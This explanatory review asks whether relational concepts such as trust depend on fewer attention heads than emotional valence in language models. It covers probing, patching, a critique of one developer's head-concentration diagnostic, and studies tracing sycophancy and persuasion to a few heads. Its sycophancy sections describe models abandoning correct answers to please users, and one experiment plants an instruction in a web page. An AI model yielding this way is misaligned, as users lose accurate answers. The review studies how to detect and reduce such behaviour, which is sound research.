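# Whether relational and social concepts depend on fewer attention heads than emotional valence in language models

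## Attention heads, the residual stream and what a sparse concept is

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from earlier in the text to the current point, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at that point. Interpretability researchers try to find out what these parts compute. Some try to locate concepts by finding which numbers inside the model track, say, whether a review is positive or whether a speaker trusts the listener.

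Valence concepts, such as joy, sadness or positive sentiment, concern how good or bad something feels. Relational concepts, such as trust, being addressed, being watched or deferring to someone, involve at least two parties. According to a conjecture from April 2026, language models handle relational concepts through a few attention heads but spread valence across their whole internal state. Competing views are that emotion also depends on a few heads, and that the apparent difference comes from how researchers measure concepts. Nobody appears to have compared the two kinds of concept under matched conditions, so for now the evidence comes from studies with other purposes. The question matters to developers who want to detect when a model has recognised a test or is manipulating someone, because they have to choose where in the model to take measurements.

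### How a layer updates the residual stream

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, an interpretability tool for non-experts, give the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every token gets a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds to that vector. The running total is the token's residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and every layer reads from it and writes back to it by addition. Leaving normalisation steps aside, one layer changes one token's vector like this:

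new residual = old residual + sum of the head outputs + MLP output

In notation close to that of Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, the same update is

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = r_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} o_i^{(\ell,h)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $i$ is the token's position, $\ell$ the layer and $H$ the number of heads in that layer.

The old residual, $r_i^{(\ell-1)}$, holds the token's embedding, a starting vector that doesn't depend on the surrounding words, plus everything that earlier layers have added. Each head in a layer adds its own vector, $o$, without input from the layer's other heads. The MLP then computes its output, $m$, from this token's vector alone, which already includes the head outputs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the MLP as combining the information the heads have brought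 in and supplying associated knowledge. For example, once one vector contains both "Golden Gate" and "Bridge", an MLP can add "in San Francisco". After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An attention head performs two separable computations. The first determines how much weight each token gets. The head multiplies the current token's vector by a learned matrix to produce a query, and multiplies the vectors of that token and all earlier ones by a second matrix to produce keys. Later tokens are masked, so they get no weight. The dot product of the query and each key is a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The second computation determines what the head copies. The head multiplies each token's vector by a third matrix to produce a value, a much shorter vector,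 often of 64 or 128 numbers. It then averages the values using the weights and multiplies the result by a fourth matrix to produce a full-length vector, which is added to the residual stream.

Beckmann and Queloz give the example "A scared, winged creature". At "creature", a head whose queries match the keys of adjectives gives most of its weight to "scared" and "winged" and copies them into the vector for "creature", which makes "fly" or "dart" more likely as the next word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a real case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. The prompt mentions visits to Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". A small set of heads copies the name. These heads give weight to the earlier "Sally" partly because its vector contains a component for names of aunts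 and uncles. When the researchers removed that component from the heads' keys, Haiku produced generic aunt names instead.

An attention head scores a pair of tokens by multiplying values computed from one token's vector by values computed from the other's, so it can respond to a combination of properties that neither token has alone. Heads are therefore a natural place to look for relational concepts, although a trained model may represent them elsewhere.

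### Reading a concept and changing it

Most methods in this field assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs. Activations further along that direction represent more of the concept. This is a well-supported working hypothesis.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations that predicts whether a concept is present. Applied to the residual stream at the end of a restaurant review, a valence probe returns a single score, high for praise and low for complaint. Researchers find the weights in several ways. Difference of means needs no training. It subtracts the average activations over the negative reviews from the average over the positive ones. Logistic regression adjusts the weights until the scores separate the labelled examples as well as possible. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*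 (2026) points out that logistic regression can work better when the averages of the two classes are a poor guide to the boundary between them. Probes are usually evaluated by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 ranks nine in ten such pairs correctly, and one with 0.5 does no better than chance.

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about a concept, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the model uses it. In steering, they add a direction to the activations and look for a change in behaviour. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between pairs of activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings. Adding the direction for "blissful" at the words describing an activity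 raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the direction for "hostile" lowered it by 303.

Ablation switches off a component by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many texts. If ablating a head stops the model from completing "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the head contributed something to the answer, but that could be information about the landmark, the grammar or the language of the text. Activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value from another run, is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) generally recommends it over ablation. In the paper's example, an experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in", saves a component's activation, and inserts it into the run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model is now more likely to answer "Paris", the component carries information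 about the landmark, because nothing else differs between the two prompts.

Such a patch tests whether a component is enough to produce a behaviour. Patching the other way, from a run without the behaviour into a run with it, tests whether the behaviour needs the component. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can produce the behaviour, removing one changes nothing. Trained models contain such backup heads, and in work that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. Kamath and colleagues suspected backup heads in the Aunt Sally experiment too. They had to alter roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they stopped the other heads from adjusting. The number of heads a concept "depends on" is therefore partly a result of how the experiment is done.

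The direction that best detects a concept in a model's activations can also differ from the one that best steers the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a continuous range of directions for sentiment and truthfulness in three models. The range ran from a probe that corrects for the spread within each class to the plain difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probing direction was. Sentiment is a valence concept, but they tested no relational concept, so expecting the same gap for trust would be an extrapolation.

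### Valence concepts and relational concepts

Psychologists disagree about what valence is, and *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence* urges researchers to say which meaning they intend, such as a subjective feeling of good or bad. For a language model, we can claim only that it represents how good or bad something feels to somebody, which does not require the model to feel anything.

Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the residual stream of one large model over stories about each of 171 emotions. The main axis along which the resulting directions differed ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and positions on it correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. This is direct evidence that a probe can read valence from the model's residual stream, but it doesn't show how many heads put it there.

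*Relational Reasoning and Educational Applications* (Richland and Zhao, 2026) explains that relational concepts get their meaning from the relationships they take part in. "Neighbour" and "barrier" name roles, while "apple" names a thing with its own shape and colour. The order of the roles also matters. *A Phone in a Basket Looks Like a Knife in a Cup*, a study of how people see relations between objects, gives the example that a cat on a mat is different from a mat on a cat. Similarly, Ana's trust in Ben is different from Ben's trust in Ana. To track trust properly, a model has to connect the right people in the right order, whereas it can register a gloomy mood without assigning it to anyone.

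Some concepts are both relational and emotionally valenced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes being grateful *to* someone, which links a beneficiary, a benefactor and a deed, from being grateful *that* something is so, which needs no benefactor. One can be grateful that it rained. Shame feels bad and also involves a real or imagined audience before whom the person falls short.

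Even clearly relational concepts carry some emotional valence. Trust is usually pleasant and being watched is usually unpleasant, so a probe that separates trusting passages from distrustful ones may only be detecting pleasantness. A fair comparison between relational concepts and valence would need relational examples that differ in who does what to whom but have the same valence.

### Three claims behind the word "sparse"

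A concept is sparse in reading if a probe can decode it well from a few heads but badly from the rest. If every head carries the concept, any five of them will decode it, so good decoding from a few heads is little evidence of sparsity on its own. A concept is sparse in cause if changing only a few heads is enough to change the behaviour tied to it. It is sparse in position if the model represents it at only a few tokens, however many heads take part.

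A concept can be sparse in reading but not in cause or position. Suppose a model has 1,000 heads, and the tenth token of a 200-token prompt reveals that a manager is reading along, which makes the model write more formally. Suppose also that a probe on the outputs of four heads detects "being watched" with an AUROC of 0.95, while no other head gets beyond 0.55. The concept is then sparse in reading. But the formal tone survives when the experimenter ablates all four heads, because several hundred others each pass on a trace that is too faint to decode singly but strong enough in sum to keep the tone formal. The concept is therefore not sparse in cause. If the four heads write it at every token after the tenth, it is not sparse in position either.

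In a different hypothetical model, only two early heads move the information about the manager to later tokens, and ablating them restores the casual tone. But 600 heads in later layers draw on a residual stream that now contains this information, and a probe can decode it from any of them. "Being watched" is then sparse in the heads that cause the change in tone, but not in the heads from which it can be decoded. In another model, hundreds of heads each write part of the concept into the residual stream at the full stop that ends the sentence about the manager, and hundreds more read from that position and pass on only a signal for formal tone. The concept is then sparse only in token position.

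There is evidence to support choosing the full stop. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) asked Llama-2-13B whether the statement that Chicago is in Canada was true. They then patched in residual-stream vectors, one token and one layer at a time, from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". Patching moved the answer towards "TRUE" at three places: the city name, the end of the statement (its last word and the punctuation after it), and the end of the prompt, where the answer was due. They infer that the model stores a summary of the statement's truth at the end of the statement. Because they patched whole vectors, the experiment cannot show how many heads contributed.

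When a concept is sparse in position, the choice of read-out position, the token or tokens at which a probe reads the activations, matters. Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion probe readings at the colon just before the assistant's reply correlated at 0.87 with the emotion in the reply, compared with 0.59 at the punctuation closing the user's message. Someone who compared trust at one of these tokens with sadness at the other could mistake a difference between tokens for a difference between concepts.

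### Why "in heads" and "in the residual stream" overlap

The layer equation rules out a strict choice between locating a concept in attention heads and locating it in the residual stream. Whatever a head writes becomes a term in the sum and stays there through every later layer unless some component writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain heads and MLP neurons do clear out old information this way. A head in turn takes its only input from the residual streams of the tokens it reads, so a concept in its output either was already present at those tokens or arose from the way the head weighted them.

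Sun and colleagues observed an attention head adding information about the model's choice to the residual stream in a Llama-3 model answering multiple-choice questions. Just before the head, a three-dimensional projection of the residual stream showed little sign of which option the model would pick. Just after it, the projected vectors formed four clusters, one for each option. It therefore seems wrong to locate the choice only in the head, since the stream also represents it.

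How easily a probe reads the concept can differ between a head's output and the residual stream. If a head writes into dimensions that other components don't use, a probe on the residual stream can put all its weight on those dimensions and do as well as a probe on the head. There is some room for this, since a single head writes into a small part of a stream that can have thousands of dimensions. But many components share that space. Beckmann and Queloz describe how models appear to store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. As a side effect, activity on one concept registers faintly on another. Adding up the outputs of every component also dilutes the signal of any single head by a calculable amount. A difference of means ignores the spread within each class, so it has less protection against this noise than a probe that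 corrects for that spread.

Suppose a probe for trust reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on one head's output and 0.75 on the residual stream at the same token, just after that head's layer. The stream includes the head's contribution, but the probe on the stream may have had too few examples to find the right weights among thousands of dimensions, or other signals may overlap with the one it needs. A larger training set would help to tell these explanations apart. Neither result would show whether the model's behaviour depends on that head. The experimenter would have to patch the head to test that.

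## The view that relational concepts run through a few heads

The earliest known statement of this view is *amygdala* (Overstreet, 2026), a note that the programmer Kent Overstreet attached to a change in his code on 18 April 2026. He was building a tool to read emotions and other states from a language model's residual stream while the model writes, and he used a difference of means as the direction for each state. In the note he suggested that "meta-relational" concepts, such as recognition, trust and vulnerability, "plausibly live in a sparse attention-head circuit" and not in the total that the residual stream holds. He reasoned that such a circuit would explain why averages taken on the residual stream blur these concepts.

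This is a working note in a personal project, and Overstreet gave no data with it. He also didn't mention valence. The idea that models spread valence across their whole internal state comes from the note's contrast between relational concepts and the rest of his collection, which was mostly emotions and states of mind. He singled out the relational concepts as the ones that averages blur, and he took an even spread over heads as a sign that averages work well. Nobody else appears to have made this claim about relational concepts, although there are arguments and some evidence for parts of it.

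### Why a relation might need only a few heads

The best argument for the conjecture starts from the architecture. A text usually mentions the parties to a relation at different tokens, and in a standard transformer only attention heads carry information from one token to another, along what *Where is the Mind?* (2026) calls "attention streams". In the sentence "Ana gave Ben her key and never asked for it back", the model needs attention to bring together the information about Ana, Ben and the key. Beckmann and Queloz mention heads that may specialise in linking pronouns to the nouns they stand for, which is one of the links needed here.

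Valence often needs no such link. "Awful" is negative by itself, and a gloomy passage may contain a dozen words like it. Almost any head that copies from the passage will copy some of that negative valence, so we would expect many heads to carry it. Ana's trust in Ben depends on a few particular tokens, and only heads that attend to those tokens will carry it. Relational concepts would therefore depend on few heads, as well as needing attention.

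Sofroniew and colleagues report a finding that fits this view. The emotion representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5 track whichever emotion matters at the current token, and don't by themselves keep a lasting record of how any one character feels. The researchers think the model can still follow a character's feelings by attending back to earlier tokens. If so, the emotion is available at the current token, but the model needs attention to link it to a person. The researchers did not count the heads involved.

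But valence depends on context too. In "not good", the model has to combine two tokens to get the valence right, and only attention can do that. Sofroniew and colleagues also varied only the number in the template "I just took X mg of tylenol for my back pain". The emotion probe readings shifted as the dose moved between safe and dangerous levels, although the sentence has no frightening word in it. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gave Overstreet the idea of looking at individual heads, also notes that attention can pick up emotional cues from other tokens.

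*Whether, Not Which* (2026) compared texts full of emotion keywords with clinical texts that had none. Attention followed the same pattern for both sets at the token where the researchers took their measurements. They concluded that the residual stream already contained the emotional content by then, and that attention was reading it from there. This is consistent with valence being widely available in the stream. However, attention weights at one late token don't show how many heads gathered the content earlier.

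The argument also has a problem on the relational side, because some words name relations. A probe can detect "trusted" or "betrayed" from the word alone, even if the model has not computed who trusted whom. Attention is needed to combine information from several tokens, which both kinds of concept require only sometimes. If the architectural argument is right, "not good" should depend on attention much as Ana's key does, and the bare word "trusted" should not. Overstreet's conjecture instead predicts a difference between trust and valence however the text expresses them. An experiment could test these predictions against each other with one-word and several-word versions of each concept, but nobody appears to have run it.

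A concept can also need attention without depending on only a few heads, since hundreds of heads could each copy part of a link. And a few heads can be enough to control something that isn't relational. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) developed a method for finding the components that most affect a long response, and used it to steer refusal, sycophancy and writing style through a small set of attention heads. Unlike sycophancy, which needs someone to flatter, writing in verse instead of prose isn't relational.

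### How the residual stream could blur a concept

Overstreet also claimed that the residual stream hides what the heads carry, because a signal from a few heads can get lost in the sum. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, made the same argument about demographic identity four months later. Robbani gave Mistral-7B short descriptions of 169 groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, and tested whether groups that differ more in their answers to real surveys also differ more in the model's activations.

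Individual heads matched the survey differences better than the residual stream did. Some of that advantage could be chance, since Robbani picked the best of 1,024 heads, and some could come from comparing a head's 128 numbers with the stream's 4,096. Robbani therefore chose the heads on one part of the data and scored them on another, and also tried random 128-number projections of the stream. For groups defined by religion and party, the correlation with the survey was 0.44 for heads, 0.17 for the stream and 0.18 for the projections. Heads did better in five of the six types of group and nearly tied in the sixth.

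This is direct evidence that a pattern can show up in heads and be much fainter in the residual stream, at least when whole vectors are compared without training a probe to find the right dimensions. Applying it to trust is an inference, because being a Democrat or a Hindu, unlike trust, doesn't require a second party. If demographic identity is diluted in the same way, dilution isn't specific to relational concepts. The pattern also had little to do with the model's predicted answers, which moved by less than 2 per cent of their error when Robbani replaced the entire identity in the prompt.

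Simple averages can preserve relational information. *i and thou turning the mirror on the machine*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes extracting one direction for the model's persona and another for the user's, then subtracting one from the other. The resulting direction captured the stance between the two parties and steered the model more strongly than either original. Successful steering doesn't show which heads normally compute that stance.

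Valence may also come out so clearly simply because it is a large signal. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) averaged hidden states for nine categories of emotion and found that the averages differed most along valence. The paper attributes this to valence dominating the variation among emotional texts. A signal that large will remain after averaging, however many heads contributed to it. Trust may look blurred simply because it changes the activations less.

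### How Overstreet's measure works

To find out which concepts sit in a few heads, Overstreet wrote a diagnostic that computes a "head concentration" for each concept in each layer. It uses the short vector that each head produces just before the final matrix turns it into a full-length one. For trust, the steps are:

1. Run the model on every story in the collection and save each head's vector at the story's last token.
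2. For each head, average the vectors over the trust stories, and subtract the average over all other stories, including neutral ones. The length of the resulting vector is the head's norm, $d_h$.
3. Divide $d_h$ by $s_h$, a measure of how much that head's vectors vary over the other stories. The result is the head's selectivity. This step stops a head from ranking high just because its activations are large.
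4. Pick the ten heads with the highest selectivity.
5. Add up the norms of those ten heads and divide by the sum of the norms of all heads in the layer.

If $T$ is the set of ten selected heads and $H$ the number of heads in the layer, the head concentration is

$$C = \frac{\sum_{h \in T} d_h}{\sum_{h=1}^{H} d_h}$$

Overstreet took a value above 0.5 to indicate a sparse circuit, in which "a handful of heads route the concept". He wrote that a concept spread evenly over all heads would score about n/k, where n is the number of heads and k the number selected. The correct value is k/n. With 40 heads and 10 selected, k/n is 0.25, while n/k is 4, which is impossible because a share can't be larger than 1.

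### Why 0.5 is a poor threshold

The even-spread value depends on the number of heads in the layer, so a fixed threshold means different things in different models. An even spread gives 10/24 = 0.42 with 24 heads and 10/16 = 0.63 with 16 heads. In a 16-head model, the diagnostic would therefore indicate a sparse circuit even if every head contributed equally to the concept. In a model with ten heads or fewer, every concept would score 1.

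We can also work out how much the ten selected heads have to stand out. If their norms are on average $r$ times those of the remaining heads, then

$$C = \frac{10r}{10r + (H - 10)}$$

which exceeds 0.5 when $r$ is greater than $(H-10)/10$.

| Heads in the layer | Concentration if the spread is even | Strength the ten heads need, relative to the others, to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.6 times |
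| 24 | 0.42 | 1.4 times |
| 40 | 0.25 | 3 times |

The instructions for the project, *Amygdala Readout Vector Training* (Overstreet, 2026), name Qwen3.5-27B as the model. Qwen's model card lists 24 heads with 256 numbers each. About an hour after adding the diagnostic, however, Overstreet described a layout of 40 heads with 128 numbers each, which would make 0.5 a fairly demanding threshold. The diagnostic takes the head count from the model's settings, so it would still divide the vectors correctly. But with 24 heads, the ten selected heads would only have to be 1.4 times as strong as the others to count as a sparse circuit.

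Ordinary differences between heads could produce a ratio like that. A head whose activations vary a lot will show a large difference between almost any two small sets of stories, even random ones. The problem is worse with few stories, and some of Overstreet's concepts had only one or two. Shuffling the concept labels many times and recomputing the concentration each time would give a better baseline. Trust would then count as concentrated only if its real score stood out from the shuffled ones.

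The measure can also miss a sparse concept, because it selects heads by selectivity but adds up their raw norms. Suppose ten heads in a 24-head layer each have a norm of 0.1 and a spread of 0.05, while the other fourteen each have a norm of 1 and a spread of 2. The ten heads have a selectivity of 2, compared with 0.5 for the others, so they separate trust from the other concepts much more cleanly. Yet their norms add up to only 1 out of a total of 15, which gives a concentration of 0.07. A sum over all heads would hide this kind of signal, and the diagnostic would score it as far from sparse.

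Qwen3.5-27B poses a further difficulty because only 16 of its 64 layers use standard attention. The rest use Gated DeltaNet, which the Hugging Face article *Qwen3.5* describes as a form of linear attention that updates a hidden state as it goes through the text. These layers can also carry information from one token to another, so they could link Ana to Ben, but the diagnostic skips them. The project's instructions give layers 3, 18, 33 and 36 (counting from zero) as an example. Only layer 3 of these has standard attention, so someone following the example would get head scores from just that one early layer.

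The diagnostic never switches off or patches a head, so even a corrected version of the measure would show only whether a concept can be read from a few heads, within one layer and at one token.

### No head-level result

Overstreet was less cautious in his code comments than in the note. In the comments, he stated as fact that concepts such as trust often give a weak signal in the residual stream but a strong one in individual heads. He wrote this before the diagnostic had produced any output. According to his log of changes to the training scripts, he added the diagnostic at 20:37 on 18 April and fixed a crash in what he called the "first real training run" at 20:52. That run had crashed at a check that came before the analysis of heads.

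The log also has no earlier result in which averages blurred trust or recognition. The first blurring it records, at 20:59, was among "content", "cozy" and "sensual", whose directions in layer 63 were so similar that Overstreet suspected they stood for only one or two distinct things. All three are pleasant states, and none requires another person. Layer 63 has standard attention, so the diagnostic could have produced head scores for it, but Overstreet reported none.

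Overstreet returned to heads once more that evening, at 21:41, when he raised a setting in another method because the old value discarded too much detail to tell whether a concept "lives in head H". Half an hour later he added an alternative training program built on an existing software library. His entries over the following days deal mainly with the training stories and unrelated parts of the project. The log up to 24 April and Overstreet's later entries, which run to 1 May 2026, contain no head-level result for any concept.

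## Sycophancy and persuasion traced to a few heads

Other researchers have intervened on individual heads to study persuasion and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the facts. Both involve deference to another party, so these studies are the closest thing to causal evidence about relational concepts. Their results help show whether only a few heads cause each behaviour.

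### Early work on models that back down

A common test of sycophancy is to ask a model a question, object to its answer and see whether it backs down. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, found that Llama-2-13B switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 81 per cent of the time. To find the heads involved, they wrote two versions of the user's reply, one doubting the answer and one agreeing with it, that both end by asking whether the model is sure. They patched each head's output from the agreeing version into the doubting one and measured how much less the model favoured "Apologies" over "Yes" as its first word. About 4 per cent of the heads had a noticeable effect.

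As Chen and colleagues ablated these heads one after another, the rate of apologies fell from 100 to 18 per cent. Accuracy after the objection rose much less, from 30 to 44 per cent. The heads therefore seem to control the apology more than the answer, which makes sense because the researchers selected them by their effect on the first word.

They also retrained only the 64 strongest of the model's 1,600 heads, a method they called pinpoint tuning. The share of cases in which the model stood by its answer rose from almost zero to 72 per cent. But retraining 64 random heads raised it to 60 per cent on average. Evidently, retraining many different sets of heads can make a model stand firm, so the success of pinpoint tuning is weak evidence about which heads originally made it back down, and the ablation is better evidence.

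### Reading sycophancy in one place and controlling it in another

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) directly compared heads with the residual stream in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked two small models, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The models answered in their own words, the user politely doubted the answer, and the models answered again. A larger language model graded both answers. They counted a case as sycophantic only if the first answer was right and the second wrong, because changing a wrong answer after an objection can be good.

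They then trained logistic regression probes to tell sycophantic dialogues from the others. In Gemma-3, a probe on the residual stream reached 99.6 per cent accuracy at layer 15, and one on the MLP outputs reached 97.3 per cent around layer 10. They also trained a separate probe on each attention head, but only a small subset of heads, mostly in the middle layers, gave high accuracy.

Genadi and colleagues tested which of these signals the model uses by steering each kind of component with the direction its probe had learned. Among the heads, they chose those with the most accurate probes and varied how many they steered and how strongly. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned.

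| Intervention | Gemma-3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random direction, MLP | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Probe direction, MLP | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Probe direction, heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering the heads worked best in both models, which fits the part of Overstreet's conjecture about a sparse circuit. In Gemma-3, steering the residual stream had no benefit, although a probe there detected sycophancy almost perfectly. The probe's accuracy does not fit his suggestion that the residual stream blurs relational concepts, although he had averages in mind, not trained probes. It also means that a monitor, which only has to detect sycophancy, may not need the heads.

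The result for Llama 3.2 is much stronger than the one for Gemma-3. The reported percentages correspond to a test set of 164 questions, a fifth of the benchmark. On that basis, steering the heads cut abandoned answers in Llama 3.2 from 44 out of 85 to 21 out of 84. Steering the same heads in random directions accounted for about 9 points of that 27-point drop. In Gemma-3, abandoned answers fell from 35 out of 86 to 31 out of 90, a difference that could easily be chance. On two other benchmarks, MMLU and ARC, steering the heads lowered sycophancy by 1 to 8 points, but for Llama 3.2 on MMLU, a plain instruction to stay truthful did slightly better.

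The accuracy of Gemma-3's second answers rose from 42.6 to 53.6 per cent, a gain of about 18 questions. But the model had first answered roughly 10 of those 18 wrongly, so the intervention did more than stop it from giving in. To test whether the intervention simply made the model more truthful, Genadi and colleagues steered along a direction for truthfulness from earlier work. This made both the first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often the model abandoned a correct one. The two directions also pointed slightly away from each other, with an average cosine similarity of −0.22.

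The experiment's design could also explain the weak results for the residual stream. The researchers steered with logistic regression weights at every location, but Sadeghi and Becker's results for sentiment and truthfulness suggest that a difference of means might have controlled sycophancy better from the residual stream. The researchers also searched over the number of heads, which gave the heads an extra setting to tune. A fairer comparison would try both kinds of direction at every location and tune each location equally.

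### Did the probes detect an apology?

The probe was 99.6 per cent accurate, but what it detected is open to question. Genadi and colleagues illustrate their data with two dialogues about whether *Tyrannosaurus rex* lived closer in time to *Stegosaurus* or to humans. The dialogues are identical until the model responds to the user's objection. In the sycophantic one, the model tells the user they are "absolutely correct to question me", apologises and changes its answer. In the other, it acknowledges the doubt but repeats the right answer.

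Since later tokens are masked, both dialogues produce identical activations until the model's second reply begins, and only a probe that reads the reply can tell them apart. If the rest of the data follows this pattern, a probe could score very well by detecting "My apologies". The method description doesn't specify which token positions the probes read, but two other findings fit this explanation. Accuracy was already high in the early layers, where we would expect a probe to detect wording more easily than a decision to give in. The 32 heads with the most accurate probes in Gemma-3 also attended mostly to the user's objection and the model's own apology.

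The steering results suggest that the heads do more than register an apology. In several published examples, Gemma-3 still apologised after steering but kept the right answer. In the dinosaur example, it told the user they were right to question it, then repeated that *T. rex* and humans were closer in time. Chen and colleagues' ablations had nearly the opposite effect, removing most of the apologies but improving accuracy much less. The two studies may have found heads for different parts of backing down.

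A better test would apply the probes to the activations at the last token before the reply, when the model has processed the objection but not yet written an apology. High accuracy there would show that the activations predict sycophancy. The published accuracy may only show that the probes can detect sycophancy already written in the reply.

The abstract's description of sycophancy as "most linearly separable" in the attention activations also doesn't fit the figures. In Gemma-3, the residual stream already reached 99.6 per cent accuracy, so no head could beat it by more than 0.4 percentage points. The results do support the claim that steering works best at the heads. Even the concentration in a few heads depends partly on the probe, because more heads gave high accuracy when the researchers used small neural networks, which can also detect non-linear patterns.

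### How persuasion changes the option a head copies

Sun and colleagues traced persuasion through a model in more detail than anyone has traced sycophancy. They used 489 factual questions with four options each. Before the options appeared, the user either said they had no preferred answer or argued for a particular wrong one, appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. These arguments changed 34 to 63 per cent of the correct answers in four models: Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B.

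For each head, the researchers took its output from the neutral run and patched it into the persuasive run. The restoration score is the average rise in the probability of the correct answer:

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i^{\text{patched}} - p_i^{\text{persuaded}}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of cases in which the argument had clearly won the model over. In Llama-3, one head stood out from the other 1,023. Patching head 24 in layer 17, or L17H24, raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points, while the next best head managed 12. Gemma-3 and OLMo-2 also had one dominant head each, and Qwen3 had two in the same layer. The researchers call these decision heads.

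They then worked backwards from the decision head to the persuasive text. Suppose option B is correct and the user argues for option D. The full chain runs as follows:

1. Heads in earlier layers attend to keywords in the user's argument, such as the name of the wrong answer.
2. These heads change a single feature in the residual stream at the tokens of the options, so that D scores higher on it relative to B.
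3. The decision head, at the last token of the prompt, now gives more weight to D than to B.
4. It copies the identity of D into the residual stream, and the model answers "D".

Sun and colleagues tested the last two steps by giving the decision head, L17H24, its attention weights from the neutral run while leaving the values it copies unchanged. The probability of the correct answer rose by 42 points, compared with 47 when they patched the head's whole output. The head therefore copies whichever option it attends to, with little reasoning about the argument, and persuasion works mainly by changing which option it attends to.

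The feature in the second step determines where the head attends. An attention score normally depends on thousands of numbers from each of two tokens, but the researchers found that a much simpler product approximates it well enough to pick out the option:

$$\text{score}_j \approx (u_q \cdot r_{\text{last}}) \times c \times (u_k \cdot r_j)$$

Here $r_{\text{last}}$ is the residual-stream vector at the last token, $r_j$ is the vector at a token of option $j$, $u_q$ and $u_k$ are fixed directions, and $c$ is a constant. The first two factors are the same for every option, so the ranking depends only on the feature value $u_k \cdot r_j$, a single number per option token. Changing this number can flip the answer. For example, suppose the first two factors multiply to 2, and the feature is 1.0 for B and 0.4 for D. The scores are then 2.0 and 0.8, and if these were the only two options, softmax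 would give B 77 per cent of the weight. If the user's argument raises D's feature to 1.5, D's score becomes 3.0 and D gets 73 per cent. When the researchers artificially raised the feature for one option, all four models became more likely to choose it, while changes along random directions had a negligible effect.

For the first step, Sun and colleagues replaced the keywords in the argument with anonymous substitutes and patched attention outputs between the two versions. Patching had much effect in only a few middle layers, mostly several layers before the decision head. When they held the decision head's attention fixed, patching those layers no longer changed the answer much. This is good evidence that the earlier layers affect the answer through the decision head and not by some other route.

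The decision heads respond to more than a repeated name. When the researchers replaced the wrong answer's name with a description, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, persuasion worked less often, but the same heads still ranked highest. L17H24 alone recovered 67 per cent of the probability that the correct answer had lost. Training that altered how the decision heads compute their keys also made the models harder to persuade, raising accuracy on persuasive prompts by 12 to 41 points. The same training on random heads in the same layers had almost no effect.

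Within this task, then, persuasion takes effect through only a few heads. Interventions at each step support this, and the result holds across four families of models. A second task, in which the models chose the best of four web pages and one page contained an instruction to favour it, gave similar results. It is less clear whether persuasion is a relational concept in the sense of the conjecture. A decision head's output identifies an option, but it need not contain any information about who argued for that option or whether anyone did. A model could represent "this user is trying to persuade me" across hundreds of heads and still pass the resulting choice through L17H24.

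### Do the heads belong to persuasion or to multiple choice?

A model answers a multiple-choice question with one letter, at one token. Any influence on the answer, social or not, would then have to pass through a head that fetches the chosen option. If so, the question format explains why so few heads matter, and the result doesn't show that social concepts themselves depend on few heads.

The best evidence for this objection comes from Sun and colleagues' own second experiment, which used the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ). Each question has an ambiguous version, which gives too little information to answer, and an informative version, which adds a passage that settles the question. Nobody is trying to persuade the model, and changing the answer is the right response to the new evidence. The researchers patched every head's output from the informative version into the ambiguous one and measured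 how much the probability of the supported answer rose.

| Model | Decision head | Gain under persuasion (points) | Gain with ordinary evidence (points) | Rank with ordinary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | L17H24 | 47 | 41 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | L29H11 | 66 | 47 | 1 |
| OLMo-2 7B | L18H19 | 36 | 31 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H31 | 36 | 2 | 3 |
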